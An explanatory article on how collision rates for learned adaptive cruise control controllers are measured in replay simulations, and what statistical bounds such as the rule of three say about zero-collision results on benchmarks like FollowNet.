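# Collision rates for learned adaptive cruise control, and what a zero-collision result supports

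## Adaptive cruise control and learned controllers

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance function that holds a speed set by the driver and slows the car when needed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Mitsubishi put the first such system on the market in 1995, according to the review *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023). Engineers have traditionally written by hand the rule that sets the car's acceleration. Researchers now also train neural networks to set it, and often test them in simulation behind lead vehicles whose motion comes from recordings of real traffic. Some report that the trained controller never collided. How much that result shows depends first on what ACC is supposed to do, and then on the statistics, the simulation and the recordings.

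### What ACC does and who is driving

The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), lists three inputs: the distance to vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands. Radar, lidar (ranging with laser pulses) or cameras measure the distance. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a control unit then calculates an acceleration, which actuators on the throttle and brake apply. The system switches automatically between holding the set speed on an open road and holding a distance behind a slower vehicle. A learned controller replaces only the step that calculates an acceleration from the speeds and distance.

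ISO describes the aim of ACC as relieving the driver, which makes it a convenience function, and the standard does not require it to react to stationary objects. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), by contrast, acts only when a hazard appears ahead and the driver does too little about it. It then brakes, or adds force to weak braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes both functions on the Ford Mustang Mach-E, where a driver can switch AEB off and keep using ACC. In the owner's manual, Ford warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". So a simulated collision in a test of ACC alone might not have been a crash in a car that also had AEB, and a controller that avoids collisions without AEB has done somewhat more than ACC is meant to do.

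A third function, lane centring, steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A chart in SAE Update (2022) lists Level 1 as lane centring or ACC, and Level 2 as both together. The scale excludes AEB because it intervenes only for a moment.

At Level 2 the human remains responsible. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes the same point about Level 1 with the example of a person who stops watching the road while ACC is on. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. The automation does not have to give a warning. Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the driver has to notice the problem and step in unprompted. On the road, a bad decision by the controller therefore usually becomes a crash only if the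 driver also fails to correct it, whereas a simulation of the controller has no driver.

### Gap, headway and time to collision

Call the vehicle ahead the leader and the vehicle under control the follower. The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so it is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its present speed. (ISO uses "time gap" for this quantity. Some researchers measure headway as the time between the two vehicles passing the same point, which adds the leader's length, so published headways are not always comparable.)

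Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes it as the time left before two road users collide if both keep their current motion. TTC is defined only when the follower is faster than the vehicle ahead, a condition that *AgentDrive* (2026) includes in its formula.

A simulation in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) illustrates gap, headway and TTC. A car doing 80 km/h changes lanes in front of an ACC vehicle doing 110 km/h, leaving a 10 m gap. The ACC vehicle covers 30.6 m each second, so the headway is 0.33 s. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, so the TTC is 1.2 s, and only emergency braking will help. In a milder version, both vehicles drive at 80 km/h with the same 10 m gap. The headway is still short, at 0.45 s, but the gap is not closing, so there is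 no TTC.

Headway still matters in the milder case. Suppose the leader brakes to a standstill and the follower brakes equally hard after some delay. The follower needs extra room equal to its speed multiplied by the delay, so it stops in time only if the delay is shorter than the headway. No human driver reliably reacts in 0.45 s. People routinely drive at such headways and usually don't crash because, as Kesting and colleagues point out, leaders rarely make a full emergency stop for no reason. TTC assumes that both vehicles carry on as they are, so it doesn't account for the risk that the leader will brake.

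Researchers disagree on how low a TTC must be to count as dangerous. *AgentDrive* classes a TTC under 0.5 s as unsafe and one under 1 s as a near miss. In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found thresholds from 1.5 s to 5 s in earlier work and chose 7 s for their controller.

### The hand-written comparison

Most papers on learned controllers compare them with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000 as a description of human drivers. It leads the classic car-following models in citations, by the count of Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*. The whole model is one formula for the follower's acceleration:

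acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/g)²]

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ the speed it would like to drive, g the gap and d the gap it would like to have. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and the exponent δ, usually 4, sets how the acceleration fades as v approaches v₀. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the gap shrinks below the desired one, the last term takes over and the car brakes. The desired gap itself depends on the situation:

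d = g₀ + max(0, vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)))

The first part, g₀, is the distance kept in a standing queue. T is the desired headway. The last part grows with the closing speed Δv, so the car brakes early for a slower leader, at about the comfortable deceleration b if there is room. For a car, Kesting and colleagues use v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.5 s, g₀ = 2 m, a = 1.4 m/s² and b = 2 m/s².

In their milder cut-in, at 80 km/h, the follower's desired gap is 2 + 22.2 × 1.5 = 35 m, but the actual gap is 10 m. The formula then gives a deceleration of about 16 m/s², twice the simulation's physical limit of 8 m/s². This is far too strong a reaction to a car that is not getting any closer, so they designed a softer version for real vehicles, which brakes at no more than 2 m/s² in the same situation. In the emergency cut-in at 110 km/h, however, the gap fell to 4 m with the softer model, compared with 5.5 m with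 the original.

The harshness is also why the IDM has a reputation for never crashing. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control*, an earlier paper on ACC strategies, states that the IDM "guarantees crash-free driving". Zhou and colleagues add that this holds only if the situation does not require more braking than the vehicle is physically capable of. They also conclude that a driver model built not to collide is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety.

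So a learned controller with zero collisions has often only matched the hand-written baseline. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), the IDM with a companion rule for lane changes had no collisions and the lowest average speed of all the configurations. A purely learned controller drove much faster and had a collision rate of 3.4%. A zero-collision result is therefore hard to judge without the speeds and gaps, since a controller can achieve it by driving slowly and leaving large gaps.

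### Learning from recorded drivers

Imitation learning, one of the two main ways to train a controller, trains a network to reproduce recorded human driving. The network takes the gap and the speeds at one moment as input and outputs an acceleration. Training adjusts the network until the resulting motion matches the human driver's.

Matching recorded driving on average is a different goal from avoiding collisions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to minimise the squared error in the gap for *FollowNet*, a public car-following benchmark. Both collided in simulation in nearly every data set, while the IDM did not. Squared error penalises a gap that is 2 m too short as much as one that is 2 m too long, even when the leader is only 2 m away. Errors also accumulate, because a slightly wrong acceleration changes the next gap. After enough small errors, the network is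 in a situation that no recorded driver was in, so it has no example to copy.

Zhu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that human drivers may not be the right model to imitate. Humans may drive badly, and passengers may not want a car that drives like a human.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains the controller with rewards instead of examples. The controller drives in simulation, receives a reward at every step based on the reward designer's definition of good driving, and learns by trial and error to increase its total reward.

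The controller that Zhu and colleagues trained is typical. Its reward adds up three terms with equal weight:

- For safety, the logarithm of TTC/7 whenever the TTC is below 7 s, and nothing otherwise. The term is negative, and it falls without limit as a collision gets closer.
- For efficiency, a bonus that peaks at about 0.65 for headways near 1.3 s. Its shape comes from the headways of recorded drivers.
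- For comfort, a deduction for jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes.

With natural logarithms, a TTC of 3.5 s gives a penalty of 0.69, which just cancels the largest possible headway bonus. The controller will therefore trade some safety margin for efficiency, at a rate its designers chose. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) instead penalises closeness to other vehicles, up to a cap. Chen and colleagues reward their controller for keeping close to the recorded gap and add an explicit penalty for collisions, so it combines the two ways of learning.

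The algorithm in both Zhu's and Chen's work is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common choice because it outputs any acceleration in a range, where some older methods pick from a short menu. It trains two networks. The actor takes the follower's speed, the relative speed and the gap, and returns one acceleration. The critic takes the same three numbers plus an acceleration, and estimates the total future reward. Training then repeats a short cycle:

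1. The actor drives one step, with some random noise on its output so that it tries new things, and the program stores what happened.
2. The critic looks at a random batch of stored steps and moves its estimate for each towards the reward received plus 0.99 times its estimate for the following step. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply that second estimate, which keeps the training stable.
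3. The actor shifts towards accelerations that the critic scores more highly.

With steps of 0.1 s, the discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward ten seconds ahead about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Ten seconds is long enough to complete most braking manoeuvres.

Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on 938 recorded events and compared it with the human drivers. The TTC dropped below 5 s in about 8% of events with the controller driving and in nearly 35% with the humans. This is a real improvement, but TTC was part of the reward, so the comparison partly confirms that the training worked. The controller's acceleration limits matter more for collisions. Its output runs only from −3 to +3 m/s², the range seen in the recordings. In the emergency cut-in above, losing 8.3 m/s within 10 m requires braking at 3.5 m/s², even if braking starts at once and the leader holds its speed, so no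 amount of training could have prevented that collision under these limits.

### The recordings

Both learning methods and most of the tests use a few public data sets. Researchers divide the data into car-following events, in which one vehicle follows the same leader in one lane, typically for at least 15 seconds.

highD comes from RWTH Aachen University, whose researchers filmed traffic on six roads around Cologne from a drone and located each vehicle to within 10 cm. The US Federal Highway Administration made NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) with cameras mounted high above American freeways and streets. Its most used part is 45 minutes of building congestion on about 500 m of Interstate 80 in California, on one afternoon in April 2005. The Safety Pilot data come from a US Department of Transportation trial of communication between vehicles, in which instruments on board logged ordinary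 people's driving. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has released 20-second scenes that its cars recorded with cameras and lidar, mostly at low speed on city streets. Lyft's scenes last about 25 seconds and include human drivers following autonomous vehicles as well as the reverse.

### Three meanings of "zero collisions"

A report of zero collisions normally means that nobody observed a collision in a particular test. Chen and colleagues report zero collisions for their DDPG controller on all their data sets. That count holds for the events, simulator and lead vehicles they used.

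A reader thinking about real cars probably wants to know how often the system would collide in use. This is a rate per kilometre or per hour, and for any real vehicle it will be above zero, however small. *VLM-CASE* reports its failures per distance driven, which makes tests of different lengths comparable. A count of zero collisions is evidence about the rate only if the amount of driving in the test is known and that driving resembles the driving in use.

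The third meaning is that a collision is impossible under stated assumptions. This requires a proof, which applies only when those assumptions hold. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach, to learned ACC controllers. In its ACC task, the lead vehicle drives at constant velocity, so a guarantee can cover every starting position and speed within the task's bounds without covering a lead vehicle that brakes, which is the case most people would worry about.

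The IDM shows how much the three can differ. It comes with a crash-free guarantee and had no collisions in either of the tests mentioned above. Yet if a vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead while driving 50 km/h slower, avoiding it takes a deceleration of 9.6 m/s². A car whose brakes can manage only 8 m/s² will hit that vehicle, whether the IDM or any other controller is driving.

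## How a replay test produces a collision rate

Chen and colleagues got the zero-collision result for their DDPG controller from a replay test, a simulation in which the lead vehicle repeats its recorded motion while the tested controller drives the follower. The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a measure of how much driving the test contained. Both the number of collisions and the amount of driving depend on the tester's choices, starting with which stretches of recording to use.

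### Cutting the recordings into events

FollowNet combines five public data sets with different formats. To make them comparable, Chen and colleagues ran the same extraction program over each one. The program identifies the vehicle ahead of each car and keeps a stretch of recording as a car-following event under these conditions:

- The leader stays the same throughout.
- The stretch lasts at least 15 seconds.
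- The two vehicles are in the same lane or less than 2 m apart sideways, depending on what the data set records.
- The cars do not stand still for more than 90% of the time.

highD has a stricter filter. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *EnsembleFollower*, use practically the same set of highD events and describe dropping those with more than 5 seconds of slow or stopped traffic.

The result is 80,908 events. In the files that Chen and colleagues released, each event consists of four series of numbers: the gap, the follower's speed, the relative speed and the leader's speed. The files don't include lanes or neighbouring vehicles, so the leader is the only other car the tested controller encounters.

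Similar rules can produce different sets of events. Zhu and colleagues also required a single lane, a single leader and more than 15 seconds, and got 1,341 events from Interstate 80, where Chen and colleagues got 1,930. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) sets the minimum at 30 seconds and keeps only pairs of cars. Any such rule removes driving situations as well as noise. For example, a car that cuts in and leaves within 15 seconds is not the leader in any FollowNet event.

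Chen and colleagues then randomly split the events in each data set into 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 15% for the final test. The three parts are fixed files, so other researchers can count collisions on the same events.

Choosing a controller on validation events separate from the test events keeps the choice from inflating the test results. Zhu and colleagues had no validation set, only 938 training events and 403 test events. They trained for 60 rounds and chose the controller with the highest average reward on the test events. This inflated its test results, though probably not by much, since it earned similar rewards on both sets. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses 1,341 NGSIM events with the same 938/403 split.

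A random split also does not fully separate the test events from the training events. In a line of traffic, the follower in one event is often the leader in another, so the same wave of braking can appear in the training data and, one car further back, in the test data.

### Driving one event

At the start of an event, the simulation gives the follower the speed and gap that the human driver had at that moment. From then on, the controller sets the acceleration a at every step. Zhu and colleagues update the state with three equations, here written with Δv as the closing speed and v_L as the leader's recorded speed:

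v(t + Δt) = v(t) + a(t)·Δt

Δv(t + Δt) = v(t + Δt) − v_L(t + Δt)

g(t + Δt) = g(t) − ½·[Δv(t) + Δv(t + Δt)]·Δt

The step Δt is 0.1 s, which matches NGSIM's ten measurements a second. Han and colleagues use 0.04 s for highD, which has 25 measurements a second. The equations treat the car as a point mass that does exactly what the controller commands. The loop repeats until the recording ends, and the simulation then resets the follower for the next event. If the gap falls below zero at any step, the event counts as a collision.

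Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 15 m apart. The leader brakes at 4 m/s² for three seconds, slowing to 8 m/s, then holds that speed. The follower's controller can brake at no more than 3 m/s², the limit Zhu and colleagues set. In the first step, the leader slows to 19.6 m/s while the follower is still travelling at 20 m/s. The closing speed rises from 0 to 0.4 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 0.02 m to 14.98 m. After the second step, the gap is 14.92 m.

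The table continues this calculation for two followers. One starts braking at 3 m/s² after 0.5 s, the other after 1 s.

| Time (s) | Leader's speed (m/s) | Early follower: speed (m/s) | Early follower: gap (m) | Late follower: speed (m/s) | Late follower: gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 15.0 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 16 | 18.5 | 13.4 | 20 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 17 | 8.5 |
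| 3 | 8 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 3.6 | 8 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 12.2 | −0.06 |
| 4.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.0 | – | – |

The early follower slows to the leader's speed with a 3 m gap remaining. The late follower's gap is 0.4 m at 3.5 s and below zero at the next time step, so this event is a collision, with a closing speed of about 15 km/h.

Each event is recorded only as a collision or no collision. The early follower's TTC fell to 1.4 s, but it counts the same as a follower whose leader never braked.

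The equations do not limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Han and colleagues noticed that learned controllers sometimes command an acceleration very different from the one a step earlier. With acceleration limited to ±4 m/s² and 25 steps a second, jerk can reach 200 m/s³, whereas the recorded drivers in highD stayed between −3.5 and 6.7 m/s³. Han and colleagues therefore capped jerk at 10 m/s³ in either direction.

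FollowNet's DDPG controller had a mean absolute jerk of 33.4 in highD, compared with 0.09 for the IDM. Its zero collision rate in highD therefore depends on a simulated car that can execute commands a real car probably could not.

### FollowNet's collision counts

Chen and colleagues tested five models. Two are hand-written formulas, the IDM and the older Gazis–Herman–Rothery (GHR) model, which sets the acceleration mainly from the speed difference. The three learned models are a plain neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which also uses earlier steps, and the DDPG controller. DAS1 and DAS2 are two parts of the Safety Pilot data. The table gives the number of collisions, with the share of test events in brackets.

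| Data set | All events | Test events (15%) | Plain network | LSTM | GHR, IDM and DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 12,540 | 1,881 | 75 (4.0%) | 7 (0.4%) | 0 |
| DAS1 | 16,658 | 2,499 | 291 (11.6%) | 274 (11.0%) | 0 |
| DAS2 | 24,247 | 3,637 | 87 (2.4%) | 56 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Waymo | 1,440 | 216 | 10 (4.6%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| NGSIM | 1,930 | 289 | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Lyft | 24,093 | 3,614 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

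Chen and colleagues state their rates per thousand events. The plain network's 75 collisions in 1,881 highD events therefore appear as 39.87, and its rate in DAS1 as 116.44. Reading these figures as percentages would overstate the rates tenfold. The DAS1 figure cannot be a percentage, because each event can count only once and the rate therefore cannot exceed 100%.

A single collision rate for the whole benchmark depends heavily on one data set, DAS1. Over all 12,136 test events, the plain network collided in 3.8% and the LSTM in 2.8%. Without DAS1, these rates drop to 1.8% and 0.7%.

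Every model had a collision rate of zero on Lyft, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the large gaps in those recordings. The Lyft results therefore cannot distinguish a good controller from a bad one. The DDPG controller's zero on DAS1 is more informative, because both networks collided in more than a tenth of the events there.

The IDM's zero-collision results are unsurprising. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot simulation in which the leader braked in front of a follower driven by the IDM with its default settings. The vehicles never made contact because the default IDM keeps large gaps.

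Hand-written models can collide in a replay test. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) replayed 60 sequences of congested traffic. The IDM and two other models with a built-in minimum distance had no collisions, while two models without one collided in two of the sequences.

The fitting procedure can also make a zero-collision result more likely. When Han and colleagues fitted the IDM and other hand-written models to the highD recordings, they added a penalty for crashes, so the search avoided parameter values that led to collisions. Of FollowNet's three learned models, only the DDPG controller was trained with a collision penalty. The table therefore compares models fitted or trained with a penalty to models trained without one. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces collisions, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning itself is safer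 than imitation.

A measure of near misses would help distinguish between zero-collision results. The "minimum" TTC that Chen and colleagues report for each model is probably an average over events, which would hide the near misses. It can't be the lowest value in the test, because the plain network's figure in DAS1 is 33.8 s even though it collided 291 times there, and TTC approaches zero in every collision.

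### The same collisions per event, hour and kilometre

FollowNet calculates the collision rate by dividing the number of collisions by the number of events. This is convenient because each event either ends in a collision or doesn't, but most people outside the field don't think about driving in 15-second units. The rate for the plain network's 75 collisions in highD looks very different in other units. The calculation below assumes that every event lasts 15 seconds, the length Chen and colleagues set for highD, and that the cars travel at about 80 km/h, a typical speed in those events.

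| Divide by | Driving in the highD test | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,881 | 4.0% |
| Hours | 7.8 | 9.6 per hour |
| Kilometres | about 630 | one every 8 km |
| Time steps of 0.04 s | 705,375 | 0.011% |

The same 75 collisions can be reported per event, per time step or by driving time. Avoiding a collision in 96% of events sounds mediocre, and avoiding one in 99.99% of time steps sounds excellent, but a controller that hits the car in front every six minutes is unusable.

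The rate per time step is the most misleading of the four. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so recording the same drive at 50 steps a second instead of 25 would halve the rate without making the driving any safer. Rates per hour and per kilometre are the most useful because they can be compared with real driving.

These tests are also small. If every event lasts 15 seconds, FollowNet's whole test set amounts to about 51 hours of driving. The DDPG controller's zero collision rates therefore come from about as much driving as a commuter does in under two months at an hour a day.

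A rate per event also depends on event length, because a longer event gives the controller more time to fail. Chen and colleagues repeated the highD test with 30-second events. Judging by the rates, this test had only 197 events. GHR, the IDM and the DDPG controller again had no collisions.

The plain network collided in 17 events, or 8.6%, more than twice its earlier rate. Its hourly rate rose only from 9.6 to 10.4 collisions, so nearly all of the per-event increase comes from the events being longer. The LSTM got worse by both measures. It had 14 collisions, and its rate rose from 0.4% to 7.1% per event and from 0.9 to 8.5 per hour.

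Chen and colleagues call the outcomes similar to those of the 15-second test, which is fair for the plain network but not for the LSTM. Small errors may have had more time to build up. The longer events may also contain different traffic, since a car must be fairly slow to stay in view of a drone for 30 seconds. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Collision rates per kilometre can also mislead, because some kilometres are much more dangerous than others. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two safeguards that brake when a simulated car is at risk. In a test that deliberately contains far more dangerous situations than ordinary traffic, the car with the rule-based safeguard had 8.5 collisions per 1,000 km. Corrected for how rare those situations are, the estimate for ordinary driving is 8.0 collisions per million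 km.

The mix of situations changed the collision rate by a factor of about 1,000. It also changed the learned safeguard's advantage over the rule-based one, from 12% fewer collisions in the dangerous mix to 40% fewer in the ordinary mix. A rate per kilometre therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of situations in which it was measured.

### Which collisions count

Most simulations stop an event at the first collision, as Chen and colleagues do when training the DDPG controller. Otherwise, the simulation would continue with the cars overlapping. In the worked example, the late follower would reach the leader's speed 1.4 s after the collision, at a gap of −3 m, and could then overlap the leader for the rest of a 15-second event. A program that treated each time step with a negative gap as a collision would count 115 instead of one.

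When a replay stops at a collision, the rest of the event goes untested. The late follower drove for only 3.6 of its 15 seconds, so a rate per hour should use the time actually driven. This would matter a lot for a controller that crashes in most events, but it hardly matters in highD, where the test would have lost only 4% of its driving time even if all 75 collisions had come at the very start of their events.

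Errors in the recorded data cause some collisions. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions errors in the NGSIM recordings, such as vehicles that stand still while their recorded speed is above zero, and avoids replaying the recordings because these errors can cause crashes. Chen and colleagues take the Interstate 80 events from a corrected version of the data and smooth the recordings they use. Without such cleaning, a collision could be counted against the controller even though the other car never moved as recorded.

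It is harder to decide whether to count collisions that no controller could have prevented. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a no-collision rate over more than 50,000 scenarios and notes that some tend to end in a collision whatever the tested vehicle does. Counting these collisions as failures raises every controller's measured collision rate by an amount that depends on how many such scenarios the tester included.

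*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) simulates the tested car driving between two others. It combines 20 braking levels for the car ahead with 20 for the car behind and runs each pair 100 times, for a total of 40,000 runs. A line on the map of results marks off the combinations in which an ideal emergency stop would leave enough room. The reported success rate is 99%, and the map shows whether an ideal stop would have left enough room in the runs that failed.

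Deleting the unavoidable cases is riskier. If 30 of 1,000 events end in a collision and the tester removes 20 as unavoidable, the rate falls from 3% to about 1%. The lower rate may be right, but it depends on how hard the tester assumes the car can brake.

In the worked example with a starting gap of 5 m, a controller that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² closes 6 m on the leader even if it reacts instantly, so it always collides. A car that reacts instantly and brakes at 4 m/s², like the leader, keeps the 5 m gap. If the tester uses the controller's own braking limit to decide what was avoidable, the event is left out of the count, and the controller gets a better score because its brakes are weaker.

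*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a language model to write scenarios intended to make a simulated car crash, so it aims for a high collision count. It counts only avoidable collisions. With a learned controller driving, it reports an avoidable collision rate of 84%, 192 avoidable collisions per run, and 62 per 100 scenarios. The 84% and the 62 per 100 can't have the same denominator, but a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other.

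### Replay tests that do find collisions

Some learned controllers do collide in replay tests. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five controllers in traffic replayed from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. Their own controller had a crash ratio of 0.09, which means it hit another vehicle in 9% of episodes. They mainly compare it with PPO-Lag, a reinforcement-learning method that limits a safety cost during training, which had a ratio of 0.15. The other three had ratios of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.39. Their controller was also the fastest, averaging 21.9 m/s compared with 19.5 m/s for PPO-Lag, so its lower crash ratio did not come from driving slowly.

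The task involved much more than car following. The controller had to reach the rightmost lane of a busy highway, choosing at each step whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It could hit vehicles beside and behind it as well as the one in front. The recorded vehicles only repeat what they did in 2005, so those behind the controller could not brake when it moved into their lane. Some of the crashes may therefore result from the replay rather than the controller's driving.

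In simulated traffic, where the other drivers react, the same controller had crash ratios of only 0.01 to 0.02. The 75% reduction in crashes in Huang and colleagues' abstract also comes from simulation. In the replay test, the reduction is 40%.

*REINS* (2026) reports similar results on highD, the data set on which FollowNet's DDPG controller had no collisions. The REINS planner, which also does more than car following, collided in 6.1% of cases, and the strongest competing planner collided in 12.8%. Neither result contradicts the DDPG controller's zero, because following one car in one lane is much easier. But these tests were hard enough that every controller sometimes failed, so they can show which one fails less often.

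## How many collision-free trials a claim needs

A collision-free test gives an upper confidence bound on a controller's collision rate, which is the highest true rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. Dividing collisions by episodes gives a reasonable estimate when a controller collides in 9% of episodes, but when it never collides, this gives a rate of zero, which is implausible for a real vehicle. The upper bound for a collision-free test depends only on the confidence level and the number of independent trials.

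A trained controller normally gives the same output for the same input, but its failures can be treated as a matter of chance because its inputs are unpredictable. Butler and Finelli make this argument for any software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program doesn't wear out, and it is either right or wrong for a given input, so its failures look random only because the inputs do. In a replay test, the unpredictable input is the leader's recorded motion, so replaying the same event twice with the same controller counts as only one trial.

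### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an event ends in a collision, and assume that the events are independent. The controller gets through one event with probability 1 − p, and through n events with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean test would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

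For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 collision-free trials, the rule gives a bound of 3%, and the exact formula gives 2.95%.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) defines 95% confidence in a bound to mean that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester knew about the controller before the test.

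If the controller collides once, the 5% has to cover both a clean test and a test with one collision:

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Each further collision adds another term from the binomial distribution. When the test is a length of driving time T and not a number of events, the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. The chance of a clean test at a rate of λ collisions per hour is e^(−λT), so the bound is 3/T. For small rates, the two distributions give nearly the same bounds:

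| Collisions in the test | 95% upper bound per event | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0/T |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7/T |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3/T |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8/T |

### What FollowNet's zeros rule out

The DDPG controller that Chen and colleagues trained had no collisions in any of FollowNet's test sets. The next table gives the exact bounds, treating events as independent. The hourly figures assume every event lasts 15 seconds.

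| Data set | Clean test events | Upper bound per event | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 216 | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| NGSIM | 289 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| highD | 1,881 | 0.16% | 0.38 |
| DAS1 | 2,499 | 0.12% | 0.29 |
| Lyft | 3,614 | 0.08% | 0.20 |
| DAS2 | 3,637 | 0.08% | 0.20 |
| All together | 12,136 | 0.025% | 0.06 |

Some of these zero-collision results are strong evidence. The plain neural network collided in 4.0% of highD events. A controller with that collision rate would have practically no chance of completing 1,881 events without a collision, as the DDPG controller did, so the DDPG controller's collision rate on this kind of traffic is clearly lower.

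The DDPG controller's zero-collision result on the Waymo data is much weaker evidence. The LSTM network collided once in the 216 Waymo events, a rate of 0.5%. A controller with a true collision rate of 1 in 216 would still complete all 216 events without a collision 37% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the DDPG controller is any safer than the LSTM on Waymo.

The bound for all events together is the lowest, but it applies only to this mixture of data sets. Nearly a third of the events come from the Lyft data set, where even the plain network never collided. A controller with a collision rate well below 0.025% on the mixture could still have a rate well above that in dense highway traffic.

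### From events to hours

The 7.8 hours of driving in the highD test give a bound of 0.38 collisions per hour, or one every 2.6 hours, which is one every 210 km at 80 km/h. Stating the bound per time step, as 0.0004%, would not make the evidence stronger.

Human drivers do much better than one collision every 210 km. In 2013, the United States had 77 reported traffic injuries per 100 million miles driven, or about one per 2.1 million km. The figure covers every type of crash, not just rear-end collisions, and leaves out crashes without injuries, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is a factor of 10,000. Even if rear-end collisions were a hundred times as common as reported injuries, the human rate would still be a hundred times lower than the highD bound.

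The DDPG controller's true collision rate could be anywhere below the bound, and a 7.8-hour test is too short to show whether it drives worse than a person. The controller would need to drive about 6.3 million km without a collision to show that its collision rate is no higher than the human injury rate. That is 78,000 hours at 80 km/h, or 19 million events of 15 seconds. FollowNet has 80,908 events, including those used for training.

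A simulator can run through 78,000 hours of driving much faster than a car can. But testers first have to record that many hours of driving by different lead cars, or generate artificial driving and show that it resembles real traffic. They can also concentrate on dangerous situations and correct for their rarity, a method called importance sampling.

### A 99.95% threshold and a five-pair test

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* states that a controller trained by reinforcement learning needs a no-collision rate of at least 99.95% in validation before it is ready for use. It cites an industry white paper from 2019 and a US government document from 2017. How many clean trials would demonstrate such a rate? Setting p to 0.05% gives

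n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990

None of FollowNet's six test sets is large enough on its own, but the six combined are, and so is the paper's own test of more than 50,000 scenarios. But if the threshold applied only to the observed rate, a test of any size with no collisions would pass, including the 216 Waymo events, which support a no-collision rate of only 98.6%.

The threshold also has to specify what counts as a trial. In the paper's scenarios, the vehicles ahead of and behind the controlled ones brake to a complete stop. One collision in 2,000 hard stops might be acceptable for some uses, but the same rate in ordinary 15-second events would mean a crash every 8.3 hours of driving.

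A test of 5,990 events with no collisions allowed is also hard to pass. A controller that collides in 0.025% of events, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. One that collides at a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance. A tester can instead plan for about 9,500 events and allow one collision. The tester has to decide this in advance, because extending the test whenever a collision occurs gives a bad controller extra chances to pass.

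Some published tests are far smaller. Li and Okhrin (2021), in *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, evaluated their controller on five pairs of vehicles from Interstate 80, each recorded for 60 to 69 seconds. They compared times to collision and did not claim a collision rate. Five collision-free events would have put an upper bound of 45% per event on that rate. (The rule of three gives 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few events.) The recordings total 317 seconds, so the upper bound would be 34 collisions per hour.

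### Hundreds of millions of miles

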